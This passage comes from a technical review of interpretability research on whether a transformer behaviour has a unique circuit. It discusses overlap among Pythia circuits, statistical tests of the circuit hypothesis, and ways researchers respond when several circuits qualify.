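These circuits differ much less from one another than the sheaves of Chen and colleagues do. In the largest Pythia model, a circuit keeps about 2.8 per cent of the edges. Random circuits of that size would overlap by only 1.4 per cent, whereas these overlap by more than a third. In the four larger models, keeping only the edges common to all five conditions lowered accuracy, but keeping those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the loss. The study is good evidence that one mechanism can appear as many circuits,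 but it does not show that one behaviour has several mechanisms.

The difference appears only when researchers test the selected edges alone. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected node. In the Pythia models, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had removed.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

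Neither study measured how rare a working circuit is, but Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did so in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, for four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached a chosen size. If a task has only one circuit, random circuits should match its faithfulness only when they happen to contain it.

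Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 per cent of random circuits with 60 per cent of a model's edges contain the published circuit. If the share that are as faithful as the published circuit is also 5 per cent, the result is consistent with a single circuit. If that share is 40 per cent, other sets of edges must also work.

The two probabilities followed roughly similar curves, and the match was closer for an induction circuit than for a circuit that completes variable names in Python. On the tasks of identifying indirect objects and completing a date with a later year, the published circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. This is evidence that working circuits are rare. But the test used only 100 random circuits of each size, so it would almost certainly miss alternative circuits as unusual as those that Chen and colleagues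 found by training a mask.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outperform the model on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points, so anything from 40 to 60 per cent would do.
- **Independence.** When the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges, and repeated this at least 1,000 times.

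They included two circuits from Tracr models, whose algorithms they knew in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in Tracr models | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python variable names | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later years | Failed | Failed | Failed |

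The indirect object circuit could lose about 20 per cent of its edges, and the circuit for later years about 50 per cent, with little change in faithfulness. Each therefore contains a smaller circuit that is about as faithful, which is a mild form of non-uniqueness. A more serious form is possible, because the failures on independence show that the rest of the model still carries information about the task.

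Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers did not detect a problem. They did not measure how often these tests miss one.

### When separately trained models agree

Some searches find nearly the same circuit each time. *Represented Is Not Computed* trained three small transformers, starting from different random weights, to find a given digit of a number written in another base, and 17 of 18 connections recurred in all three models. Three randomly chosen circuits of the same size would share only about 4 per cent of their combined connections.

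The result also held when the search changed. Across 27 combinations of model and cut-off, the connections it found overlapped with the 17 shared ones by an average of 93 per cent. The circuits averaged 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.8 per cent for the full models.

This agreement is partly due to the choice of units. The study defines a connection as one token position reading from another, regardless of which heads carry the information, so two circuits could use entirely different heads and still count as identical. The study also compares one circuit per model, all found by the same procedure, and does not apply an overlap penalty to look for a second circuit in the same model. It shows that separately trained models can send information between the same positions, but there could still be many ways to do so at the level of edges.

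### Stricter tests, classes of circuits, or no single circuit

One response to non-uniqueness is to set stricter requirements for a circuit, so that fewer candidates qualify. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that this works when they ran Edge Pruning several times on the indirect object task. Some runs rewarded the circuit only for choosing the right name, while others required it to match the model's probabilities for every token. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent under the easier goal and 34.0 per cent under the stricter one. The researchers suspect that the extra overlap comes from edges that serve general prediction rather than the task. Even so, part of the variety among circuits clearly comes from the leniency of the test.

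A circuit that includes only one of two independent routes to a behaviour would fail the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues. To meet the criterion, a circuit would have to include both routes, which would make it larger and harder to understand. There is also a risk that no circuit would qualify, since none of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests of Shi and colleagues.

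Another response is to treat a circuit as one member of a class of interchangeable subgraphs, which is how *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its results. A researcher would run the search several times and report the edges that appear in most runs. For the Pythia circuits, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The method works when the circuits are variants of one another. If three runs returned circuits and no two of them shared an edge, there would be no edges to report.

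A class also needs a rule for membership, and nearly equal scores aren't enough. Suppose three circuits have accuracies of 90, 93 and 96 per cent, and circuits count as equivalent if they differ by at most 4 points. The 93 per cent circuit is equivalent to both of the others, but they aren't equivalent to each other. The rule also has to specify the inputs and the ablation. When the ablation used zeros instead of patched signals, the extra edges in the three largest Pythia models no longer raised accuracy noticeably on any words.

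The remaining option is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict what a model will do or help people control it. They note that philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon, but usually because these answer different questions or use different levels of detail. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR conflicted even though they answered the same question under the same rules.

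Whether it matters that a behaviour has more than one circuit depends on how a researcher uses the circuit. The claim that 1,158 edges are enough to choose the right name under zero ablation holds even if other sets of edges are also enough. But a researcher who wants to monitor how the model reaches its answer, or to remove the ability by deleting a circuit, needs to know whether the intact model can reach the answer another way.
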